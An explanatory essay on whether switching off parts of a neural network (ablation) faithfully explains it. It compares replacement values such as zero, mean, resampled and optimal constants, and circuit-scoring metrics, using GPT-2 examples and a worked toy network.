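# Whether switching off parts of a neural network faithfully explains how it works

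## What switching off parts of a network is meant to show

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, so the people who build a network do not know in advance how it will arrive at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the finished network. One of its basic methods, called ablation or knockout, is to switch off a part of the network while it runs and see what happens to the output.

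Switching off part of a network changes the network that the researcher wanted to explain. The altered network may produce the same answer in a different way, or fail for a reason that has little to do with what the part normally does, so an experiment that goes as planned can still suggest a wrong explanation.

### Parts, activations and runs

A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they are the same for every input. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. One complete calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers it produces are called activations, and they change with the input.

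A part, or component, is any piece of the network that a researcher can switch off on its own. It can be a neuron (which outputs a single number), a layer (a whole stage of the calculation), a connection, or a piece of a weight matrix. Much of the work on language models concerns attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a second list, a key, at every position it can draw on. Each of those positions also has a third list, its value, and the better its key matches the query, the larger its value's share in the head's output. Apart from a final matrix multiplication, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a query, and softmax turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. An attention map is a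 picture of those shares.

Any choice of how to divide a network into parts is an assumption. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the division into neurons, heads and layers naive, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Switching off a head that has two functions therefore stops both of them.

To switch off a head, a researcher runs the network on a sentence and replaces the head's output with a value that carries no information about that sentence, such as zero or the head's average output over many sentences. The weights don't change, so the network behaves normally again on the next run without the replacement. While the head is off, later steps follow their usual rules, but everything downstream of the head receives changed input, which causes much of the trouble with the method.

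A researcher can switch off the same parts for every input or choose them anew for each one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used one fixed set of heads for all their test sentences. Dynamic deactivation might instead switch off one set of heads for a sentence about Mary and a different set for a sentence about Paris. A fixed set supports a claim about a kind of sentence, usually in the form of an average, which can hide sentences on which the heads made no difference. With dynamic deactivation, each result applies to one sentence and tells us little about the next unless the sets chosen turn out to be alike. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish whether changing a part changes the behaviour on average over a set of prompts from whether it would have changed the output for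 a particular prompt, and treat these as questions that need separate evidence.

### A sentence with a missing name

Experiments of this kind need a behaviour that is narrow and easy to score. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

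Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A positive value means that Mary has the higher probability. Because softmax makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a difference of d makes Mary eᵈ times as probable as John. Over 100,000 sentences, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49%, because other continuations are possible.

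The logit difference leaves out those other continuations and compares only Mary and John. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so a head that makes the model more likely to output a name, without favoring either one, will seem to do nothing.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

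Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads and assigned a function to most of them. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this information to a further group, the name movers, which reduces their attention to "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to most, "Mary".

### Needed, enough, and how the model normally works

An account like this combines claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a part is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the part is removed. A stronger claim is that a set of parts is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour still occurs when only those parts are working. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines necessity and sufficiency in much the same way and gives ablation as the test of necessity. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit, the set of parts that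 supposedly carries out the behaviour, was sufficient by switching off every head outside it.

The strongest claim is that the model normally computes the output in this way, meaning that in an unmodified run these parts carry the relevant information, do the jobs the account assigns them and depend on one another as it describes. People usually want this from an explanation, but the other two claims, even together, do not establish it.

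If a behaviour collapses when a head is switched off, the behaviour may have needed that head, or later parts of the network may have broken down because they received numbers they do not normally receive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a case from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. If the song simply depended on that region, permanent damage should be worse. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing upsets circuits further along, so the experiment measures their reaction as well as the region's own contribution. A head that matters in ordinary runs can also seem dispensable when it is switched off, because other heads take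 over.

Testing for sufficiency is no more reliable. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate circuits, either of which can produce the output alone, so neither is necessary. An explanation that names only one circuit passes the sufficiency test but leaves out half of what the model does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that networks are prone to it because they contain so many redundant pathways.

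In very small networks, researchers can check every possible sub-network to see how many reproduce a behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They had trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour without error. Even for a single sub-network, several assignments of logical operations to its neurons fitted the activations equally well. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model, so we can't infer from this result how many rival circuits one contains. But the result does show that a perfect score can leave the mechanism undecided, and I see no reason for the problem to go away as the number of candidate circuits grows.

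Showing that a set of parts is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour still only gives a list of parts. Hu and colleagues separate a part's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs), and separate both from the way the roles fit together. They illustrate the last with a 2016 experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. Briefly silencing one half of a motor area disturbed the activity that prepares the movement, but the activity soon recovered. When the experimenters silenced both halves, it did not recover by the end of the wait. Neither result would have settled much alone, but together they suggested that the two halves were coupled and that either could keep the preparation going and restore it in the other.

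Researchers often write as if they had shown the stronger claim. Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. A typical slip is to write "the circuit" when the evidence only supports "a circuit". The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and Joshi and colleagues blame the problem on the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than on bad experiments.

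### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An account of a model is faithful if it matches the computation of the unmodified model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

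Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. As an example, they imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached any of its answers.

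Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, down to individual inputs, than require it to be perfectly faithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and anyone looking for a counter-example will always find one.

Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the circuit on its own performs the task about as well as the whole model. A circuit can score well on this measure of sufficiency and still be part of an unfaithful account, as the example of the two parallel circuits shows.

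### The case for intervening

The best reason to switch parts off is that the earlier method, explaining a model's output from its attention maps, proved unreliable. When a head places most of its attention on "Mary" just before the model outputs "Mary", the attention seems to have produced the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the evidence against that inference. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield the same predictions. The same year, Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing the most heavily attended words often had little effect, while removing words with little attention sometimes did great damage.

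An attention map shows the attention pattern that accompanied an output. The pattern may have produced the output, or both may be effects of something earlier in the network. To test this, researchers switch off a head while keeping the input and the weights the same, so any difference in the output must come from that change. Neural networks suit this test unusually well because researchers can repeat a run exactly, with and without the change. Kadem and Zheng conclude that visualisation is good for forming hypotheses and that switching off heads is the strongest available way to check them.

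They also point to practical uses of the results. In work from 2025 that they describe, researchers suppressed 32 heads linked to toxic language, and toxic output fell by 34 to 51% across several benchmarks, far more than when they suppressed heads at random. This is good evidence that suppressing these heads reduces toxic output, but weaker evidence about how the model normally produces toxic text, since many different interventions can change the same output.

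The argument against relying on attention maps alone seems sound to me, but it does not show that switching off parts of a model explains it faithfully. Kadem and Zheng are not quite consistent about this. They acknowledge that switching off a head can put the model into artificial states, that backup heads can take over its function, and that the method mainly tests whether a part is needed. But they also credit Jacovi and Goldberg with arguing that explanations from ablation satisfy the criteria of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 essay does not argue this. The closest it comes is a short account of earlier tests that erase words from the input and leave the model itself intact.

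### A network small enough to check by hand

In a real model nobody knows the true computation beforehand, so it is hard to see an explanation go wrong. A network with three parts, P, Q and R, avoids the difficulty. Its input is a signal u that is either +1 or −1, and its rules are:

- P outputs p = 3 + u
- Q outputs q = −0.5(p − 3)
- R outputs r = max(0, 1 − p)
- the final output is y = (p − 3) + q + 2r

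The expression max(0, 1 − p) equals 1 − p when that is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule that many artificial neurons follow. One can think of u as fixing which of two names is right and of y as the first name's logit minus the second's, so that y should have the same sign as u. P's output sits around a resting level of 3, and only its departure from 3 carries information about u. The two possible inputs give these values:

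| | u = +1 | u = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 3 + u | 4 | 2 |
| q = −0.5(p − 3) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| r = max(0, 1 − p) | max(0, −3) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 |
| y = (p − 3) + q + 2r | 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |

P brings in the signal, Q takes half of it away again, and the output is half of u.

If we switch off P by holding it at its average output, 3 (one of several possible replacement values), then p − 3 is 0, Q and R both output 0, and y is 0 whatever the input, so P is needed. If we instead leave P running and hold Q and R at their averages, which are both 0, the output is 1 for u = +1 and −1 for u = −1, so P is enough to get the sign right. A researcher who looked only at signs might report that the network passes P's signal straight to the output. The report would be false even though both experiments are sound, because it leaves out Q, which halves the signal in every ordinary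 run.

R outputs something other than 0 only when p falls below 1, and on ordinary inputs p is always 4 or 2. Someone who recorded R's activations on every ordinary input would see only zeros and might well call R dead. But R is connected to the output with a weight of 2, so an intervention that pushed p below 1 would make R affect the output.

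## Choosing the value that replaces a switched-off part

A switched-off part still has to output something, because later parts multiply and add whatever numbers they receive, and no number stands for "no information". In the toy network of P, Q and R, the researcher's choice of number can make P look irrelevant, necessary, or able to reverse the answer.

Let a(x) be the part's normal output on an input x, and let D be the set of inputs in the experiment. These are the usual replacements:

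| Replacement | Output in place of a(x) | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including the part's usual level | Nothing |
| Added noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is random | Fine detail about x | A blurred copy of a(x) |
| Mean | The average of a(x′) over all x′ in D | Whatever sets x apart from other inputs in D | The part's average level on D |
| Resampled value | a(x′), for an x′ drawn at random from D | Whatever sets x apart from other inputs in D | What the inputs in D share, plus details of x′ that may be false of x |
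| Counterfactual value | a(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one chosen thing changed | The original version of that thing | Everything else about x, plus the changed version |
| Optimal constant | The constant a* with the lowest average loss over D | Whatever sets x apart from other inputs in D | A fixed level that does the least damage on D |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement total if it does not depend on the input x. Noise and counterfactual values are partial replacements because both depend on x and can carry information about it.

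By the toy's rules, holding P's output at a fixed value a gives y = 0.5(a − 3) + 2·max(0, 1 − a). For u = +1, this gives:

| What P outputs | q | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 (zero) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 (mean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (value from u = −1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Replacing the value of a part P with zero suggests that P makes no difference to the network's answer. Replacing it with P's mean value makes the answer disappear, and replacing it with P's value from the opposite input changes the answer's sign.

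### Zero

Replacing a part's output with zero requires no data, but the parts that receive the zero process it like any other number, even though it seems to mean "off". P normally outputs 2 or 4, so 0 is well outside its range. Zeroing P gives the right output for u = +1 by accident. P and Q together contribute −1.5, and R, which does nothing on ordinary inputs, adds 2, so y is 0.5. For u = −1, y is again 0.5 but should be −0.5.

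*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference between zero and the mean by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. For P, the average is 3 and the deviation is u. Replacing the output with zero removes both, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation, so the two replacements test different kinds of importance. The average carries no information about the input, but later parts may still depend on it, as R depends on P's average of 3 to stay at 0.

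Zero is less arbitrary for some parts than for others. R outputs 0 on every ordinary input, so zeroing it changes nothing. Networks trained with dropout, which zeroes random parts during training, have also had a chance to adapt to zeros. Li and Janson accept that zeroing is a fair test of lost information in such networks, but they don't recommend retraining a model with dropout to study it. Retraining produces a different model, and dropout tends to spread each job over many parts, which makes the network harder to explain.

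Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that a head output of exactly zero never occurred during GPT-2 small's training. Huang also found a more basic problem in an existing piece of ablation code. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one list and then multiplies the list by a matrix, which mixes the heads together. Switching off one head requires setting its part of the list to zero before the multiplication. The code put the zeros in afterwards, which erased part of the mixed output and left every head partly on.

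Researchers who report zeroing the same head may have done it in either of two ways, and the results can be very different. Huang compared the two versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured in the two ways were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057 (1 would be perfect agreement). The two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

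### Noise

Adding noise to a part's output hides some of the information it carries. Suppose we add +1 or −1 to P's output with equal probability. For u = +1, P then outputs 5 or 3, and y is 1 or 0. The average of y is still 0.5, the normal output, and we can still tell from a 5 that u is +1. Stronger noise would hide more information, but it would also sometimes push p below 1 and activate R.

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses noise to find where a language model stores facts. Researchers add strong noise to the model's initial representation of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", which makes the model much less likely to continue with "Paris". They then restore the normal output of a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability comes back.

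Li and Janson repeated this on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, and compared noise with a constant optimised for the purpose. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, as expected if the noise had left some information behind. The constant also showed a sharper contrast between layers. At the last word of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant's results are not necessarily more accurate, though, because nobody knows independently where GPT-2 XL stores these facts.

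### The mean

Replacing a part's output with its mean keeps the part at its usual level, which avoids the problem that zero caused for P. But the part may never output its mean. P outputs 4 or 2, never the average of 3. A head that copies names produces different outputs for "Mary" and "John", and its average over hundreds of names may not correspond to any of them.

Holding P at its mean does no harm in the toy, because the output is linear in p whenever p is at least 1. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant to use when everything after a part is linear and the loss is squared error. Otherwise, the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. For example, if the toy had a fourth part that responded only to values of p between 2.5 and 3.5, that part would be inactive on both ordinary inputs, but holding P at its mean would activate it.

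The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Over both values of u, P's mean is 3. If D contained only inputs with u = +1, the mean would be 4, and switching off P would change nothing, because the average would still contain everything P conveys about u. Both means are valid, but for different tests. Using 3 tests whether it matters that P distinguishes the two values of u, while using 4 tests whether P's output varies usefully among inputs with u = +1.

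Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same templates as the test sentences but different names. This average keeps what the templates have in common, such as where the names appear, but loses which names they are. A head that only helped the model recognise the type of sentence would therefore seem unimportant, even if the model needed it.

Even a carefully computed mean can leak information about a single input. Researchers usually take a separate mean for each position in the text. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

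### Values from other inputs

Resampling takes the replacement value from another input instead of using a constant or noise. A common argument for it, given in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is that the value is at least one the part really produces.

The argument applies only to the part itself, not its surroundings. If a head's output comes from a sentence about Paul while the rest of the model is processing one about Mary and John, each set of activations is normal but the combination isn't. Li and Janson think this is nearly unavoidable, because a network's activations are so closely related that almost any intervention creates a combination the model has never produced. They judge a replacement by whether it changes how later parts behave in ways unrelated to the missing information.

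Resampled values also depend on the dataset. When D contains only u = +1, a value from another input is always 4, so P again seems irrelevant. When D contains both inputs equally, half the draws are correct and half are the opposite of the correct value. Causal scrubbing, which tests whole explanations, is also based on resampling.

Counterfactual values come from another input that researchers choose deliberately. They might keep "When Mary and John went to the shop" and swap or replace only the names. Because the two prompts otherwise match, the replacement creates fewer conflicts, and a change in the output has a narrower meaning. Mueller and colleagues say that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the experiment examines the network's preference for the right name over a random name, rather than its ability to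 produce the right name at all.

However, someone has to construct the pairs of prompts. This is easy for sentences with a fixed template, but for open-ended behaviour, such as writing a persuasive paragraph, it may be impossible to identify a matching prompt that doesn't elicit the behaviour.

### Lost information and unsuitable values

Li and Janson observe that a replacement value can damage the output in two ways. It can delete information that later parts needed, and it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, or it may clash with the other activations and produce behaviour that never occurred in training.

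In one example, there are two possible inputs, and a model relies entirely on one part to tell them apart. If that part's information simply disappeared, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of one half, and its loss would be log 2, about 0.69. If the part instead carries the value from the other input, its own information is just as absent, but the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and its loss is infinite.

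Spoofing can even occur when no information is lost. Subtracting 3 from P's output leaves u instead of 3 + u. The output still determines u exactly, but y becomes −1 for u = +1 and 2 for u = −1, so both signs are now wrong.

To separate the two effects, Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least damage while still carrying no information about the input. Write M(x) for the unmodified model's output, M(x, a) for its output with the part fixed at a, and L for the loss, which measures how far apart the two outputs are. Optimal ablation then uses

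a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over D

No total replacement can have a lower average loss than the constant that minimizes it. If g(a) is the average loss with the part fixed at a, replacing the part with zero gives g(0), and replacing it with its mean gives g(mean). A resampled value gives the average of g over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the smallest value of g. Since all these replacements remove everything the part conveys about the individual input, Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

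In the toy example, with squared error and both inputs equally common, g(a) = y(a)² + 0.25, where y(a) is the output with P fixed at a. Its minimum is 0.25, when y(a) = 0. Setting P to zero and randomly resampling it both give 0.5, so by Li and Janson's reasoning, half of P's apparent effect comes from lost information and half from unsuitable replacement values.

But two constants, 3 (the mean) and 1/3, reach the minimum loss, and the two altered networks produce y = 0 in quite different ways. R stays inactive as usual when the constant is 3. When it is 1/3, which is far outside P's natural range of 2 to 4, P contributes −8/3 to the output, Q contributes 4/3, and R contributes another 4/3, so y is 0 only because R cancels an error that the replacement introduced. The definition fixes the smallest possible loss, but it does not guarantee that the constant is unique or within the part's natural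 range.

Li and Janson start at the mean and search for the constant by gradient descent, which takes small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the toy example, a search that starts at 3 stays there, while one that starts at 0 ends at 1/3. For attention heads, Li and Janson also restrict the constant to directions in which the head can write. This excludes some impossible outputs, but not outputs much larger or smaller than any the head normally produces.

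"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" acknowledges that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. It suggests that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms that could take over a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. This is a reasonable guess about mechanisms that could do the whole task, but it is less reassuring about something like R, which cannot do the task and only happens to offset the damage.

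### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson tested the replacements on Wang and colleagues' missing-name task in GPT-2 small. They switched off each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (groups of neurons that process each position in the text separately), one at a time. For each part and each replacement, they measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities do not change.

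| Replacement | Average effect of one part | Optimal effect as a share of this effect (median part) | Rank correlation with counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual value | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing a typical part's value with zero had about nine times the effect of replacing it with the best constant, and replacing it with the mean had about three times the effect of the best constant. If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, most of the effect that earlier experiments measured on this task was damage caused by the replacement value.

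The best constant is defined as the one with the smallest effect, so it was certain to have a smaller effect than zero, the mean or resampling. Li and Janson discovered how much smaller. The last column is better evidence that the choice matters, because it compares how the methods rank the parts, and replacing parts with zero gives a quite different ranking from using counterfactual values. It doesn't show which ranking is right, because the true mechanism isn't available for comparison. Li and Janson regard counterfactual values as the best of the older methods when good pairs exist, so a high correlation with them is encouraging.

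The optimal and counterfactual effects are close for the median part, but their averages differ by a factor of more than eight, so a minority of parts must account for most of the difference. These may well be the attention heads that carry names, because a counterfactual value makes such a head supply a wrong name, while a constant can avoid favoring any name.

### Comparisons since 2025

Several newer studies ran their main experiments by replacing the switched-off part with zero, then repeated them with a mean. Most report that their conclusions held, but this agreement is often weaker evidence than it seems.

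*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looked for the 1% of units (single numbers in a model's activations) that responded most strongly to each of 67 points of English grammar. The researchers switched these units off in seven language models, first by replacing their values with zero and then with an average over grammatical sentences. In five models, the losses in accuracy under the two replacements correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL.

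Zeroing units and replacing them with their average activations gave similar results in five models, but the averages in those models were almost exactly zero, so the two experiments were practically the same. GPT-2 XL was a better test because its averages were often well away from zero, and there the two methods agreed much less. Using the mean also made the chosen units stand out far less from random ones. Across all models, zeroing lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points for the chosen units and 1.68 for random ones, while using the mean lowered it by 7.88 and 5.82 respectively.

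Similar caution applies to experiments that remove weights instead of activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing the removed weights with the average of their whole matrix had nearly the same effect as zeroing them. The averages were tiny compared with the weights. Row or column averages made more difference, particularly to the text the damaged models produced.

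Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero an arbitrary value and compare it more extensively with the mean. On six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, they switched off the parts that were repeatedly identified as important across examples of a task. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy lost with zero and the accuracy lost with the mean correlated at 0.97. For single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how Li and Subramani had selected them. Their general conclusions held with both replacements, although individual results changed. In one Llama model, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones did. The difference was 49% of the model's normal accuracy with zero and 36% with the mean.

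*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports close agreement between zero and the mean for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on those problems changed by −40.6 with zero and −36.3 with the mean, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. General ability hardly changed with either replacement. Removing several important parts together probably ruins a task whatever the replacement, so such results are weak evidence that the replacements would agree about a single head with a modest effect.

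An informal experiment that its author posted on a forum in May 2026 shows that zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean can give very different results. The experiment tested one feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many simpler signals, and it responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 in that layer reduced the feature by 57%, and the author had half written this up as a case of one head driving one feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean raised the feature by 7%. Mean replacement did not reduce the feature for any head, and the largest change was a rise of about 14% for head 2, which had shown almost no effect when zeroed.

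This is one hobbyist's result for one feature in one layer, and the author did not try resampled values. The mean may also have given the wrong answer, because it was taken over the same test sequences as the measurements, and all of them contained a repetition. If head 3's output signals that something has been repeated, its average over these sequences contains that signal too, just as P's average over inputs with u = +1 is still 4. An average over ordinary text might have given a third result.

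The replacement value also affects how automatic methods for finding important parts compare with each other. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), some gradient-based methods did well with counterfactual values but much worse with zero. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits chosen with counterfactual values scored better than those chosen with means or optimal constants, but they also used counterfactual values for scoring, which favours circuits chosen the same way. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, circuit scores varied more with zero than with the mean.

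### Which value suits which claim

Zero is the right choice for a claim about physically removing a part, for example to make a model smaller. People will then use the altered model, so it does not matter whether the damage comes from lost information or from an unusual value. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero for a similar purpose, to test what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely. A large effect in such a test does not show that the heads carried information about the input, because the unusual value could also have caused it.

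The mean is a reasonable first choice for testing whether a behaviour depends on how a part responds to differences between inputs, provided the averaged inputs differ in the relevant respect. For example, showing that a head conveys which name is right requires an average over many names, and showing that it detects repetition requires an average that includes text without repetition.

Counterfactual values suit claims about one particular piece of information. Suppose swapping only the names in the prompt changes a head's output, and putting that changed output into the original run makes the model prefer the other name. Then the head's output can determine which name the model prefers. The size of this effect is not comparable with the effect of substituting a mean. In the toy example, the counterfactual value moves y by 1 because it supplies the opposite answer, while the mean moves y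 by 0.5 because it supplies no answer.

The optimal constant is most useful for claims that the model doesn't need a part's information on a given set of inputs. If the model does as well on those inputs with a fixed value as with the part's normal output, it can do without what the part conveys about them, though it may still use that information when the part is working. The constant should lie within the part's normal range, because a value outside it may lead the model to succeed in a way it normally wouldn't. If the search has found the best constant, a large loss with that constant is stronger evidence that the information matters than a large loss with zero.

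Noise usually leaves some of the signal intact, so it is better for locating where information can be restored than for showing that a model can work without that information.

When replacing a part's output with zero and replacing it with its mean give different results, the first thing to examine is the part's average output. A researcher can subtract the average and keep the variation, as in the example where P outputs u. This preserves all the information the part carries about the input, so if the behaviour breaks, later parts depend on the average, and the effect of zeroing the part doesn't measure what it conveys about the input.

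## Scoring the parts that are left running

After choosing a replacement value, a researcher can test a proposed circuit by switching off every part outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. The result is usually a percentage. Small differences in method can change it substantially, so percentages from different experiments may not be comparable.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

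Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. The scores use the value of m from four runs: the full model, the circuit with everything else off, the rest of the model with the circuit off, and a baseline with everything off.

faithfulness score = (m of circuit − m with everything off) / (m of full model − m with everything off)

completeness score = (m of the rest − m with everything off) / (m of full model − m with everything off)

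*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines both scores this way. Subtracting the baseline removes credit for lucky guesses. A model choosing among three answers may be right a third of the time with everything switched off, so a circuit that does no better should score 0.

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 100% and a completeness score of 0%. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score is better. A low score means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

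A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its parts changes the faithfulness score. In practice, researchers often look for the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen score.

The faithfulness score is evidence about whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and the completeness score is evidence about whether the behaviour needs that circuit. In Wang and colleagues' example of a model with two identical circuits, an account that names only one of them scores 100% on both. The high completeness score exposes the omission, because it means the model still produces the behaviour when the named circuit is switched off.

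Minimality helps test whether every listed part belongs in the circuit. Without it, the whole model would qualify as a circuit, since it scores perfectly on the other two measures. But a minimal circuit may leave out parts the model uses. When either of two parts can do a job alone, the search can drop one without making the circuit perform worse, even if both are active in every ordinary run.

In the toy network, with u = +1 and mean values as replacements, the output is 0.5 for the full network and 0 with everything off. This gives:

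| Circuit | y with only the circuit on | Faithfulness score | y with only the circuit off | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 200% | 0 | 0% |
| Q | 0 | 0% | 1 | 200% |
| P and Q | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| P, Q and R | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0% |

P and Q together form the right circuit for ordinary inputs. Adding R changes nothing, so the three-part circuit is not minimal. P alone scores 200% because Q, which normally removes half the signal, is off.

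A circuit containing only P gets a completeness score of 0%, the best possible, even though it leaves out Q. Q gets its signal from P, so switching off P also switches off Q. Completeness can reveal a separate route to the answer, but it can miss a part that depends on the circuit for its input.

### Scores above 100%

A circuit needs to match the model to explain it, so a score above 100% is a mismatch, even though the circuit does the task better than the model. P alone misses the toy's true output by 0.5, as far as a circuit that outputs 0 would. A circuit that scores above 100% is not the whole explanation, because either something outside it normally suppresses the behaviour or the replacement values themselves push the output towards the right answer.

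A circuit can score exactly 100% and still omit parts that affect the behaviour. If it omits one part that strengthens the behaviour and another that weakens it by the same amount, the two errors cancel.

### Averages over prompts

Researchers normally report one score for a whole set of prompts, and they can calculate it in two ways. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over their prompts for the circuit and for the full model, then divided the first average by the second, which gave 87%. The other way is to calculate a score for each prompt and average the scores.

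Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on both, and the baseline is 0. Averaging first and then dividing gives 3/2.05, or 146%. Dividing first gives scores of 75% and 3,000%, which average about 1,538%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right answer can dominate the second method, because it divides by a tiny number.

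Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this pattern when they re-tested Wang and colleagues' circuit. Averaging the separate scores gave a substantially higher result, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. So the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should have a low spread as well as a good average, since otherwise its parts may have been chosen partly because their errors balance out. They also recommend reporting the worst cases.

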